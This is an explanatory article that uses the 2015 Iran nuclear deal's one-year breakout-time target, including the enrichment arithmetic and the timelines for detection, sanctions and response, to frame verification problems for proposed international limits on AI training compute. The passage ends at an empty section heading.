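# Breakout time: from the Iran nuclear deal to limits on AI computing power

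## What breakout time measures and why an agreement would use it

Breakout time is how long a party to an agreement would need, once it decided to break the limits, to get what the agreement forbids. Diplomats and analysts have used the term mostly about Iran, whose 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers aimed to keep it about a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Some researchers now want international limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Under those limits, breakout time would be how long a government or company would need to build a kind of AI model it had promised not to build.

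Breakout time matters because these agreements rarely take the equipment away. A country that enriches uranium for power stations has machines that can also make bomb material, and a country with an AI industry has chips that could train a forbidden model. Neither wants to scrap everything, so each is already partway to a bomb or a forbidden model even while it complies. Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson write in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) that "every country has a breakout timeline." According to the group's appendix, *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, the realistic goal with Iran was to make breakout difficult and unattractive rather than impossible.

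Breakout time turns limits on the number and type of machines and the amount of stored material into a single number, which a foreign minister can compare with the time needed to respond to a violation. According to Ploughshares' *Breakout*, breakout time should be long enough for others to detect the effort and still marshal a strong response. The United States considered a year sufficient to organise a diplomatic or military response, according to a paper from the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy. Members of Congress judged the 2015 deal largely by its breakout time. Supporters praised the deal for achieving 12 months, and critics objected that it achieved only 12 months, and only for the first decade.

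### Open and hidden routes

A party can break out in two ways. In overt breakout, it uses its declared facilities and stocks, perhaps after expelling inspectors, and runs the machines as hard as it can. In covert breakout, which nuclear analysts also call sneak-out, it uses hidden facilities and stocks. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) thought overt breakout by Iran was fairly unlikely, because inspectors watched the declared sites and Iran understood that they would almost certainly catch it quickly. According to the Arms Control Association, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran would more probably use secret facilities if it ever decided to build nuclear weapons.

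A country can also combine the routes. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, who once ran inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear sites worldwide, explained that a country could enrich uranium part of the way in a known plant, then move it to a smaller hidden site for the last stage. He also warned of "creep-out", in which a party lets its stocks gradually exceed a limit without any dramatic breach. His example was the interim accord of November 2013, under which Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium gas should have been below 7.5 tons. When he wrote, no IAEA report since the accord had shown it below that amount.

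A breakout time calculated from declared machines and stocks describes the route that a violator is less likely to take. This is partly a sign of success, because the limits and the inspectors make the open route unattractive. If either went away, the open route would become the quick one again. A hidden programme usually takes longer, because the violator has to build the plant first, but outsiders may notice nothing until late, and they cannot calculate the time from equipment they do not know about.

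### The test an agreement has to pass

Detection time is the time from the start of a violation to a finding that the other parties accept as true. The definition includes acceptance because a suspicious satellite photograph doesn't settle whether a violation occurred if half the governments concerned think it shows a warehouse.

Response time runs from that finding to an action that stops the violation or cancels its advantage. An air strike might stop a violation, and so might sanctions if they hurt enough. With AI, the other side might cancel the advantage by restarting work that it had agreed to give up. Some of the response time goes on deciding what to do, and it helps to count that decision time separately, because governments can waste a great deal of it. The test is then:

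breakout time > detection time + decision time + time to carry out the response

The other parties must be able to detect the violation, agree on a response and put it into effect before the violator has what it wanted. The last two steps together make up the response time. Heinonen similarly advised looking at breakout time as a combination of the time to detect and the time to act.

The response window is breakout time minus the time needed to carry out the response. A finding that comes within this window is still useful if governments also decide what to do within it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) builds an economic model of a pause in AI development around the response window. He argues that mutual restraint can address the fear of falling behind only if each country can act in time when the other secretly advances.

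As a hypothetical example, suppose breakout would take 12 months. Inspectors need 3 months to establish a violation, governments need 2 to agree on a response, and the response needs 4 to take effect. The total is 9 months, so the agreement passes the test with 3 months to spare. Because the response needs 4 months to take effect, the response window is 8 months, and establishing the violation and agreeing on a response take 5 of those.

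Now suppose the violator gets better at hiding its first steps, and detection takes 7 months. The total rises to 13 months, so the response takes effect a month after the violator has reached its goal. The agreement has failed even though nobody has added a machine or changed a limit. The parties could also repair it without touching the machines. If they settled the response in advance and cut the decision to half a month, the total would fall to 11.5 months. The response would then take effect in time, but only by half a month, which is too small a margin for a sensible government to rely on.

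Heinonen thought detection and action times were hard to estimate because administrative delays and efforts to resolve disagreements could easily take several months. A violator can prolong these delays by disputing what the rules mean. Breakout time and detection time may also start at different points, since breakout time runs from the decision to break out and detection time from the first violation. If a party can spend two months on useful preparation that breaks no rule, those two months must also be added to the right-hand side of the inequality.

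An agreement that passes the test has some value even if nobody tries to break out, since a government that expects others to stop it in month nine has little reason to start. But the test cannot predict whether anyone will try because, as Davenport and Masterson stress, breakout time measures capacity and not intent. By mid-2020, for example, Iran's breakout time had fallen well below a year, yet the US State Department assessed that Iran had not decided to build a bomb.

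### Enriched uranium is not yet a bomb

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction that a bomb needs. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises that share. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it at high speed in cylinders called centrifuges, where the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. Each centrifuge separates the two kinds only slightly, so the gas has to pass through many in turn. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent.

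Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes in the early stages. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Removing 800 of the others leaves 200 atoms of reactor fuel, at 3.5 percent uranium-235. Removing another 165 raises the share to 20 percent, and removing only about 27 more brings it close to 90 percent. According to the Arms Control Association, enriching to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort of reaching weapons grade. The count shows why, although it ignores losses and engineers measure effort differently. A country with a lawful stock of reactor fuel has therefore already done a good part of the work.

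For Iran, analysts measured breakout time up to the point when the country would have enough weapons-grade uranium gas for one bomb. The Arms Control Association puts that amount at 25 kilograms and the Washington Institute at about 27. The larger figure probably includes the uranium-238 still mixed with the uranium-235.

Once it had enough enriched uranium gas for a bomb, Iran would still have had to convert the gas to powder, make a metal core from it, assemble the other parts of the weapon and fit the result to a missile. Estimates of how long this would take differ widely. Former American officials have said about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated six months for the material and about two years for a bomb. One untested bomb would also be worth little to a government that had just invited a military attack, and building several would take more material and so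 more time.

Analysts still had good reasons to measure the time to make enough material for a bomb rather than the time to finish a weapon. Making the material is the hardest and most expensive step. The later work is easier to hide and harder to measure, so outsiders may not be able to tell when a weapon is finished. But Davenport and Masterson warn that people mistake breakout time for the time needed to build a working bomb, which makes the danger look closer than it is and can be used to justify a military strike.

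### The vocabulary of AI training

Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, and the calculations these perform. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is the easiest ingredient of AI to govern because it is physical, and a large project often needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can detect and count. They compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

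In a training run, a model learns from vast amounts of data, often text and images from the internet. This takes far more compute than running the finished model, so an agreement could forbid the largest training runs and still let people use existing models.

A FLOP, short for floating point operation, is a single arithmetic operation on a chip, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and regulatory thresholds have been set at figures like 10<sup>26</sup>, a one followed by 26 zeros. How long a run of a given size takes depends on the number of chips, since twice as many can, in principle, finish in half the time.

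Model weights are the numbers a model has learned by the end of training. They are stored in a computer file, so anyone who gets a copy can use the model, or build a stronger one from it, without paying for the original training run. The comparison with uranium does not hold here. Sastry and colleagues point out that knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has often not been enough to get one, whereas published weights let a person with moderate expertise skip the large amount of compute that training needs. If an agreement forbids a model that already exists somewhere, breakout may take only as long as stealing its weights.

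Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs for a given capability. It improves every year as researchers find better methods, so the same chips could train a forbidden model in less time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes a cap on training compute as his working assumption and notes that AI would keep improving under it, partly because of these efficiency gains.

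The people who propose limits on training mostly fear that developers will build something they cannot control, or that others will misuse it, for instance to engineer a pandemic. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has drawn up the US–Chinese pause that Gan analyses. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people until safeguards catch up, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). As of early December 2026, no international agreement to limit training is in force. The White House has an accord with leading companies, but the steps listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord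 on Thursday* (2026) are internal controls, board reviews and outside auditors. The American and Chinese presidents have agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Many people oppose going further. President Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants laws to slow development, but even he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely.

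## How the one-year figure for Iran was calculated

American negotiators started with a one-year target and worked out the limits needed to meet it. In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, a former official of the National Nuclear Security Administration explains that their guidance was to push Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. The official compares the variables to sliders: how much enriched uranium Iran held, how far it had enriched it, and how many centrifuges of each type it could run. Negotiators could accept a looser limit on one if they got a tighter limit on another.

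In July 2015 Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed, and about 10,200 of them were enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Section 3*. Most stood at Natanz, the main enrichment plant, and the rest at Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain. Nearly all were IR-1s, an inefficient first-generation machine that Iran had copied from a Pakistani design. About 1,000 were IR-2ms, which were three to five times as productive as IR-1s, but Iran had not yet used them. Iran also held more than seven tons of low-enriched uranium gas. The usual estimate of its breakout time was two to three months.

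That stock explains why the time was so short. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU) and rate a centrifuge by how many it delivers in a year. Making enough material for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. Glaser, Mian and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program* that starting from Iran's stock would take only about 1,500. They estimated that the work would take three to four months with the 10,000 machines then running, and about two months if Iran also switched on its idle IR-1s. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives less than two months.

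### The limits and how long they lasted

The European Union's diplomatic service publishes the technical limits as the EEAS's *Annex I* to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the deal's formal name. These are the ones that mattered most for breakout time:

| Limit | Duration |
|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of them IR-1s | 10 years |
| No enrichment above 3.67 percent | 15 years |
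| No more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges use), or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years |
| Tests of advanced centrifuges only in small numbers, without keeping the enriched output | 10 years |
| No uranium at Fordow, and no more than 1,044 IR-1s there | 15 years |
| IAEA monitoring of surplus centrifuges and piping in storage at Natanz | 15 years |

The deal loosened its limits on advanced centrifuges in stages. From the end of year 8, Iran could build up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, its most powerful designs, but without rotors, the parts that spin. Six months later, it could begin testing groups of up to 30 of each. It could build complete machines only after year 10.

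So the one-year breakout time would not last as long as the limits on uranium. The Arms Control Association expected Iran's total enrichment capacity to stay level through year 13, and breakout time to stay above 12 months until then. David Albright, the head of the Institute for Science and International Security, which tracks Iran's programme, told the Senate that a negotiator had given him a lower figure, a goal of six months in year 13 (Albright, 2015, *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*). The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) put the figure for year 13 at four months after reading Iran's long-term enrichment plan, which was confidential until the Associated Press obtained it. This estimate deserves more weight than the association's because the institute's analysts had seen the plan, though they still had to guess how well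 Iran's new machines would work.

### The calculation step by step

The American government's method is classified, but officials told Albright that it was similar to the one his institute had used for years to make its own estimates with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia. Public figures and a standard formula give a result close to the official one.

The calculation begins with a quantity, here 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Centrifuges split the uranium they receive, the feed, into an enriched product and a depleted waste that engineers call tails. No uranium disappears on the way, so the feed must equal the product plus the tails, and the same holds for the uranium-235 alone. Together these two facts fix how much feed each kilogram of product needs:

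feed ÷ product = (x<sub>p</sub> − x<sub>t</sub>) ÷ (x<sub>f</sub> − x<sub>t</sub>)

Here x is the share of uranium-235 in the product (p), tails (t) and feed (f). Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent. If the tails contain 0.3 percent, the ratio is 0.897 ÷ 0.00411, or about 218. Making each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium therefore takes about 218 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves about 217 kilograms of tails. Making 25 kilograms takes about 5.5 tons of natural uranium.

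The effort comes from the value function, which puts a number on how far a batch of uranium is from an even mixture of its two kinds:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

The separative work is the value of everything that comes out, less the value of what went in, each weighted by its mass:

SWU = product × V(x<sub>p</sub>) + tails × V(x<sub>t</sub>) − feed × V(x<sub>f</sub>)

The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for natural uranium. Producing one kilogram takes 1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869), or about 193 SWU. The full 25 kilograms takes about 4,820 SWU. As a check, the formula gives 170.4 SWU per kilogram when the tails contain 0.4 percent. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* uses a spreadsheet by the weapons physicist Richard Garwin that gives the same result.

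At 0.9 SWU a year each, 5,060 IR-1s deliver 4,554 SWU a year. Dividing 4,820 by 4,554 gives 1.06 years, or nearly 13 months.

Iran would not have to start from natural uranium, though, because the deal let it keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent. About a third of that weight is fluorine, which leaves 203 kilograms of uranium. Enriching natural uranium to that level takes about 4.7 SWU per kilogram, so about 940 SWU of the work would already be done. That leaves 3,880 SWU, which reduces the time to just over 10 months.

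The last item is set-up time. Iran had arranged its cascades, the groups of centrifuges that pass gas from one to the next, to make reactor fuel. It would have had to change the piping to make weapons-grade uranium. Glaser and colleagues allowed two weeks for this, which brings the total close to 11 months.

A more careful choice of quantity accounts for most of the missing month. The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which means about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. With that amount, the same stock and two weeks of set-up, the formula gives almost exactly 12 months. The match doesn't prove that officials calculated the figure this way. The formula also assumes ideal cascades, and according to *3. Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal, the cascades at Natanz were poorly suited to making weapons-grade material.

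That inefficiency probably explains why more detailed estimates were longer than the simple formula's. Albright calculated an average of 12 to 14 months, and a minimum of 11 to 12, for about 6,000 IR-1s with 300 kilograms of enriched gas. The simple formula gives less than 10 months for that many machines, even with the larger IAEA quantity.

Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short* uses a different method to reach nearly a year. In its model, Iran first makes 1,000 kilograms of 3.67 percent uranium and then enriches all of it to weapons grade. Iran starts with 5,000 SWU of annual capacity and installs two more cascades of IR-1s every month. It has the 1,000 kilograms at the end of the seventh month and needs almost two months for the final stage, plus time to rearrange the machines. The model treats the permitted 300 kilograms as pure uranium, but counting only the uranium in the gas extends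 the first stage into the eighth month.

### How much the assumptions matter

The table below changes one assumption at a time. The base case is 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, tails of 0.3 percent, 5,060 machines at 0.9 SWU each, use of the permitted stock and no set-up time.

| Change | Breakout time in months |
|---|---|
| Base case | 10.2 |
| No use of the permitted stock | 12.7 |
| 0.7 SWU per machine | 13.1 |
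| 1.0 SWU per machine | 9.2 |
| 1.3 SWU per machine | 7.1 |
| Tails of 0.4 percent | 9.1 |
| 28 kg of 90 percent uranium | 11.6 |
| Two months of set-up | 12.2 |

Higher tails save time because the centrifuges stop before they reach the uranium-235 that is hardest to extract. But they require more feed, about 7.2 tons of natural uranium instead of 5.5. A country in a hurry would gladly use the extra uranium if it had it.

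The estimate depends most on each machine's output, which outsiders had to infer. Glaser and colleagues calculated about 0.7 SWU a year per machine from IAEA records of how much gas went into 9,400 IR-1s at Natanz over 96 days and how much enriched gas came out. Records for enrichment to nearly 20 percent suggested 0.8 to 1.0. According to *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* (Heinonen and Henderson, 2015), Washington used between 0.9 and 1.0, while Iran used 0.66.

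Heinonen and Henderson thought the IR-1's true output might be higher. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had said that IR-1s yielded "less than 2 SWUs" in practice. He presumably meant kilograms of gas rather than uranium, so they converted his figure to 1.3 SWU, which would cut the breakout time to seven or eight months. But "less than 2" is an upper limit, so 1.3 is too. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* adds that Iran had wanted a large stock of enriched uranium, so it had little reason to run its machines below their real capacity for years. An output of around 1 SWU seems a fairer assumption, though it still takes a month off the base case.

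### The dispute over stored centrifuges

All these calculations assume that Iran would break out using only the 5,060 centrifuges it was allowed to run. Under the deal it kept roughly 14,000 others, about 13,000 of them stored at Natanz as spares. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, had called it "laughable" to suppose that Iran would leave them there.

Days before the parties concluded the deal, he set out his own calculation in the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*. He accepted that the official assumptions led to about a year, then changed three of them. He assumed a bomb that needs 13 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27, which halved the time to six months. He cut that by a third, to four months, because Iran could recover some of its older uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent. He took off another month because Iran could reinstall its 1,000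 IR-2ms within two months and nearly double its capacity. He arrived at three months, hardly longer than before the deal.

The comparison is unfair because the older figure of two to three months assumed the larger bomb, and a smaller bomb would have shortened that time too. Brookings also doubted that Iran would risk everything on a first bomb with less material than the standard amount. Kuperman's argument about the IR-2ms is much harder to dismiss. Albright agreed with the official estimate under the official assumptions, but he also worried that Iran could reinstall about 1,000 IR-2ms "in several months" and bring breakout time well below 12 months.

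Defenders answered that installation is slow. Workers have to put each centrifuge in place, balance it and bring it up to speed, and if they rush, machines "tend to break in epic fashion", as Brookings put it. In its fastest expansion, Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the year after, far short of 13,000 a year. The deal also required Iran to remove the pipes, valves and electrical equipment that had served the surplus machines. Negotiators had considered leaving the centrifuges in place with the pipes disconnected, which would have been much quicker to reverse.

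Estimates of the delay ranged from three weeks to at least six months. Glaser and colleagues thought Iran would need at least six months to assemble a thousand next-generation centrifuges from stored parts and connect them. FPRI, a foreign-policy think tank, pointed out in a critique that Albright's institute had found no way of disabling centrifuges that would take more than six months to reverse. North Korea, the only country where such measures had been tried, had undone many of them faster than expected. JINSA (2022), a think tank that opposed reviving the deal, later allowed only three weeks to take equipment out of storage and reinstall it. By then Iran had built many more advanced machines. JINSA gave a total breakout time of 6.5 months, although its steps add up to 26 weeks, or about six months.

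Even on the defenders' figures, Iran could finish sooner than the base case of 10.2 months by adding centrifuges. If it added 500 IR-1s every month from the start, the fastest it had managed before, it would finish in about seven and a half months. If it had 1,000 IR-2ms running after six months, at 5 SWU a year each, it would finish in eight months, or in about six and a half if it had them running after three. The remaining machines at Fordow could shorten the time further, because Iran could keep them installed and might convert them back to enriching uranium.

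FPRI accused the administration of assuming that Iran would bring no extra machines into use for a year. Brookings wrote that the official judgement did take installation time into account. The method was classified, so outsiders could not tell which was right. Albright's longer estimates allow for the inefficiency of real cascades, and applying a six-month delay for the IR-2ms to them gives nine or ten months. Eight to ten months therefore looks like a better estimate than twelve of how long a determined Iran would have needed. That is still several times as long as before the deal.

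Kuperman wanted Iran to destroy the spare IR-1s. Brookings thought this would backfire, since Iran would then have demanded factories to make replacements for broken centrifuges, and lawful production on that scale would have made secret production harder to spot. That is a good argument for keeping some spare IR-1s but a weaker one for keeping the IR-2ms, because the deal did not allow Iran to replace IR-1s with them.

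### Uranium outside the limit

A small amount of more highly enriched uranium could matter as much as the stored machines. Iran still had about 230 kilograms enriched to nearly 20 percent, mostly as powder, scrap or reactor fuel. By the formula above, 50 kilograms of gas at that level takes almost 1,300 SWU to produce, more than the entire permitted 300 kilograms at 3.67 percent. Albright calculated that recovering this amount in the first six months would cut the average breakout time from 12–14 months to 10 or 11.

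American officials thought that Iran could not recover such uranium in time once it had been mixed with aluminium to make fuel. Albright replied with the example of Iraq, which began a crash programme in 1990 to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel. Iraq installed the equipment in four months and would have needed about six more for testing and recovery. The deal's final text partly addressed his concern. It required Iran to turn its powder into fuel plates, dilute it or send it abroad. It also barred Iran for 15 years from building a plant to convert plates or scrap back into gas, though it let finished fuel stay in the country.

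Iran could also stop getting rid of new enriched uranium. Its permitted centrifuges would make about 100 kilograms of low-enriched gas a month, and it had to sell or dilute whatever exceeded the limit. A Belfer Center policy brief warned that keeping this output would halve the breakout time "within just a few months". That seems a little fast, because a month's output saves roughly a month of later enrichment, so halving a year should take about six months of hoarding. Albright likewise thought that a few hundred extra kilograms would bring the time only to about 12 months or just below. But hoarding needs no new machines, and Iran could at first blame a broken conversion plant or a late shipment.

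### What the figure left out

Breakout time does not include the work of turning the material into a weapon, which the deal restricted separately. It banned Iran from making uranium metal for 15 years, and the annex gave no end date for the bans on computer models of nuclear explosions and on certain detonators and neutron sources. Material for a second bomb would have taken longer to produce than material for the first, because the first would have used up the permitted stock. In the base case, using only the permitted machines, Iran would have needed about 10 months to produce enough material for one bomb and 23 months for two.

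The calculation also left out hidden plants. FPRI cited a warning from Heinonen that Iran might have thousands more IR-2ms, or the parts for them, elsewhere. The deal addressed this risk by having inspectors monitor the production of centrifuge rotors for 20 years and of uranium ore concentrate for 25, so a secret programme would have needed its own supply of both.

The calculation also excluded plutonium, the other material that can fuel a bomb, because uranium remained the faster route. Iran was building a reactor at Arak that could have made enough plutonium for about two bombs a year, but it had not finished the reactor and had no plant to separate the plutonium from used fuel. Under the deal, Iran had to fill the openings in the reactor's original core vessel with concrete and rebuild the reactor to a design that makes far less plutonium. It also agreed to send all the used fuel abroad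 and not to separate plutonium for 15 years. The Arms Control Association estimated that Iran would need more than 18 months to convert the rebuilt reactor back before it could start running it.

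## Whether one year was enough to detect and respond

American officials wanted a year so that they would have time to stop Iran after it started trying to build a bomb. According to Iran Watch's *President Obama Comments on Iran Nuclear Talks in Reuters Interview (Excerpts)* (2015), Obama wanted at least a year between "us seeing them try to get a nuclear weapon" and Iran obtaining one, which would leave time for military action. A month later, in Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (2015), he said that if Iran expelled the inspectors, broke the seals and went for a bomb, "we'd have over a year to respond".

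Both remarks apply to an overt breakout, which other governments would notice almost as soon as it began, but not to a hidden plant, which outsiders might not notice for months or years. In testimony to Congress, Kahl (2013), a former Pentagon official, had covered both dangers when he defined a breakout capability as the point at which Iran could make bomb material "so quickly or so secretly" that others could not detect it and respond in time.

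### Where the number came from

None of these statements explains why the figure should be 12 months rather than 8 or 18. In April 2014, when Iran's breakout time was about two months, Secretary of State John Kerry told the Senate that 6 to 12 months would be "significantly more". He would not say whether he would accept that range, and promised only to get the longest period he could, according to Iran Watch's *Secretary of State John Kerry's Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (2014).

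In March 2014, Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, gave the best public argument for a long period in Brookings' *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran*. He expected governments to try diplomacy and sanctions first, which could take many months, and thought the legitimacy of any later attack might depend on their having exhausted both. But he wrote that there was "no definite answer" to how long breakout time should be, and that a shorter time would do if Iran expected others to catch it early and punish it severely. He thought the choice would ultimately be a political judgement.

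The negotiators settled on one year by judgement rather than by calculating the best length. It was a round number at the top of the range that people outside government were already discussing, and the negotiators thought they could get it. Analysts were using the idea of breakout time years before the negotiations, so the academic article *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* overstates the case when it describes breakout time itself as a creation of the negotiations.

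In *Limiting Iranian Nuclear Activities*, Levi (2011) tried to derive the warning time needed by asking how long each possible response would take and how likely it was to work. He concluded that three months' warning would allow a solid military response and that economic pressure would need six months or more. Neither figure is a year, but a government that wanted to try sanctions first and keep force in reserve could reasonably ask for a year's warning.

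### How long each stage would take

Detection would have been quick at the declared sites. International inspectors were in the enrichment and storage facilities every day, according to Defense One. Iran could not have started a breakout without doing something conspicuous, such as blocking the inspectors or reconnecting its centrifuges for higher enrichment. The Washington Institute for Near East Policy (2015) expected inspectors to detect a breakout at declared facilities within one to two weeks if the final deal kept the monitoring outlined that April.

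Undeclared sites were harder because the IAEA could ask to visit any place where it suspected forbidden work, but Iran could dispute the request. Annex I of the deal gave Iran and the agency 14 days to agree. If they failed, a joint commission of the parties had 7 days to decide what Iran must do. Five of its eight members were enough for a decision, so the United States, the European Union, Britain, France and Germany could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Iran then had 3 days to comply, so the whole process would take at most 24 days.

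Iran might have used those 24 days to clean up. Einhorn recounts that it had earlier razed buildings and removed topsoil at two suspect sites. But uranium is very hard to remove completely. According to the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, the IAEA found traces of processed uranium at the site of a Syrian reactor that an Israeli air strike had destroyed. So a 24-day delay would have been more useful for hiding work on explosives or electronics, which need not leave any uranium behind, than for hiding an enrichment plant.

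Under the deal's main text, restoring United Nations sanctions would take 65 days if nobody agreed to extend the process. A country first took its complaint to the joint commission, which had 15 days to settle it. Foreign ministers could then have another 15 days, and an advisory board could give an opinion in the same period. The commission had 5 more days to consider that opinion. If the complaint was still unresolved, the country could notify the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the United States could restore the sanctions even if Russia and China objected.

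Sanctions take longer to cause economic harm than to restore. Senator Robert Menendez, who chaired the committee that questioned Kerry, said that every earlier set had needed at least six months to become enforceable, and then more time to enforce. Levi also thought economic pressure would need at least six months, but he counted from the first warning. That period had to include time for inspectors to confirm that Iran had stopped, because otherwise Iran could agree to talks and finish the bomb during them.

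Force could work much faster. Levi estimated that the United States could act with as little as two weeks' notice if it had a plan ready and leaders willing to decide quickly, but he thought two or three months would be far better. Moving defences into the region to protect allies from a counterattack would take at least a month, and perhaps three. The United States might also need a few months to free itself from a crisis elsewhere, and Levi expected Iran to break out during such a crisis. Israel, with weaker forces, would probably want a month or two of warning if it had to act alone.

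### Adding the stages up

The table below adds up the stages for an open dash at a declared site and for a suspicion about a hidden one. It uses the slower end of each range and Menendez's six months for sanctions, counted from when they return. The three months for checking intelligence is an assumption, because the critics who raised the problem said only that it could take months.

| Stage | Open dash at a declared site | Suspected hidden site |
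|---|---|---|
| Noticing the violation | 2 weeks | Unknown |
| Checking the intelligence | Little or none | 3 months |
| Getting inspectors in | Not needed | 24 days |
| Dispute process | 35 days | 35 days |
| Security Council | 30 days | 30 days |
| **UN sanctions return** | **After about 2.6 months** | **About 6 months after the first suspicion** |
| Sanctions begin to bite | 6 months | 6 months |
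| **Total** | **About 8.6 months** | **About 12 months after the first suspicion** |

A full year would have been enough to detect and respond to an open dash for a bomb. If sanctions had failed by the middle of the ninth month, the United States would still have had more than three months to attack, and it could have moved its forces into place while it waited for sanctions to work. But Iran's stored centrifuges could have cut the year to between eight and ten months. The United States would then have had at most about six weeks left, and Iran might already have had the material for a bomb.

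A government willing to skip sanctions would have had far more time to spare. It would have needed two weeks to notice the dash and between two weeks and three months to prepare a response, for a total of one to three and a half months. This excludes the time a president would need to decide, for which there is no documented figure.

Even if Iran dashed for a bomb openly, its intent might not be clear at first. Levi thought the United States could gather diplomatic support in days if it caught Iran secretly making weapons-grade uranium. If Iran instead expelled the inspectors but kept making only low-enriched uranium, he thought gathering support could take months or prove impossible.

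An attack could also come too late even before Iran had enough material for a bomb. Levi thought that if Iran combined the open and hidden routes, an attack would be fully effective only before Iran moved the uranium to the secret site. But FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argued that material for two bombs would give Iran only a little deterrence, and only if a test succeeded. North Korea's tests had failed twice in a row. So Iran might still have been vulnerable to attack after making enough material for one bomb, but only if the attackers knew where the material was.

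For a hidden site, the 12 months in the table cannot be compared with Iran's one-year breakout time, because the breakout time covers only declared machines and uranium.

The answer then depends on how early suspicion arises, and the American record is mixed. According to the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, the United States learned of Natanz and Fordow several years after work on them began but several years before either plant operated. Twelve months would have been plenty in both cases. But the United States did not learn of a North Korean reactor project in Syria until the reactor was nearly finished, and it found out about North Korea's own centrifuge plant only when North Korea showed it to visiting former American officials in 2010.

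Einhorn gave reasons to expect an early warning. A secret programme would probably need its own uranium supply, a plant to turn the uranium into gas, a centrifuge workshop and an enrichment plant, and Iran would have to hide all of them while building them. Discovering any one of them would prove a violation, even if no uranium had yet been enriched. This is a good argument that a complete secret programme would be detected early. It is weaker for a small enrichment plant fed with gas from a declared site, though inspectors would probably notice a large diversion.

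### The case that a year was too short

In March 2015 three critics described in the Washington Post the steps that would follow an American intelligence report of a violation. The Tower identifies them as Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA; Heinonen, the former IAEA official; and Ray Takeyh of the Council on Foreign Relations. According to their article, which Derasat reprinted as *The Iran Time Bomb*, several agencies and the nuclear laboratories would have to examine the report before the director of national intelligence took it to the president, which could take months. The United States would then pass the information to the IAEA, perhaps slowly, to protect its sources.

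The IAEA would ask Iran for access, and Iran would question the evidence, offer a partial visit and withhold key people and data, which could take months too. The Security Council would need at least a few more months, because the United States would have to persuade Russia and China. New sanctions could begin only then, and they would take time to damage an economy that trade and investment had just revived. The United States could attack without waiting, but the three pointed out that it had never used force in response to a breach of an arms control agreement.

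The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* put more of the blame on incentives. Governments that had spent years negotiating a deal would not want to find Iran breaking it, and might prefer to ignore violations. If evidence emerged, they would argue about what it meant. A dispute of this kind had already occurred under the interim accord, when Iran fed uranium gas into an advanced centrifuge. The United States told Iran to stop, but Iran denied any violation and said it would go on testing whenever necessary. American experts also disagreed over whether illicit purchases for the Arak reactor broke the accord or only the sanctions.

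Both articles predicted that Iran would cheat gradually. It had gone from a few hundred centrifuges to 19,000 without ever taking a step large enough to provoke a severe response. If each violation seemed too small to justify a crisis, governments might never decide whether to respond.

### The case that a year was more than enough

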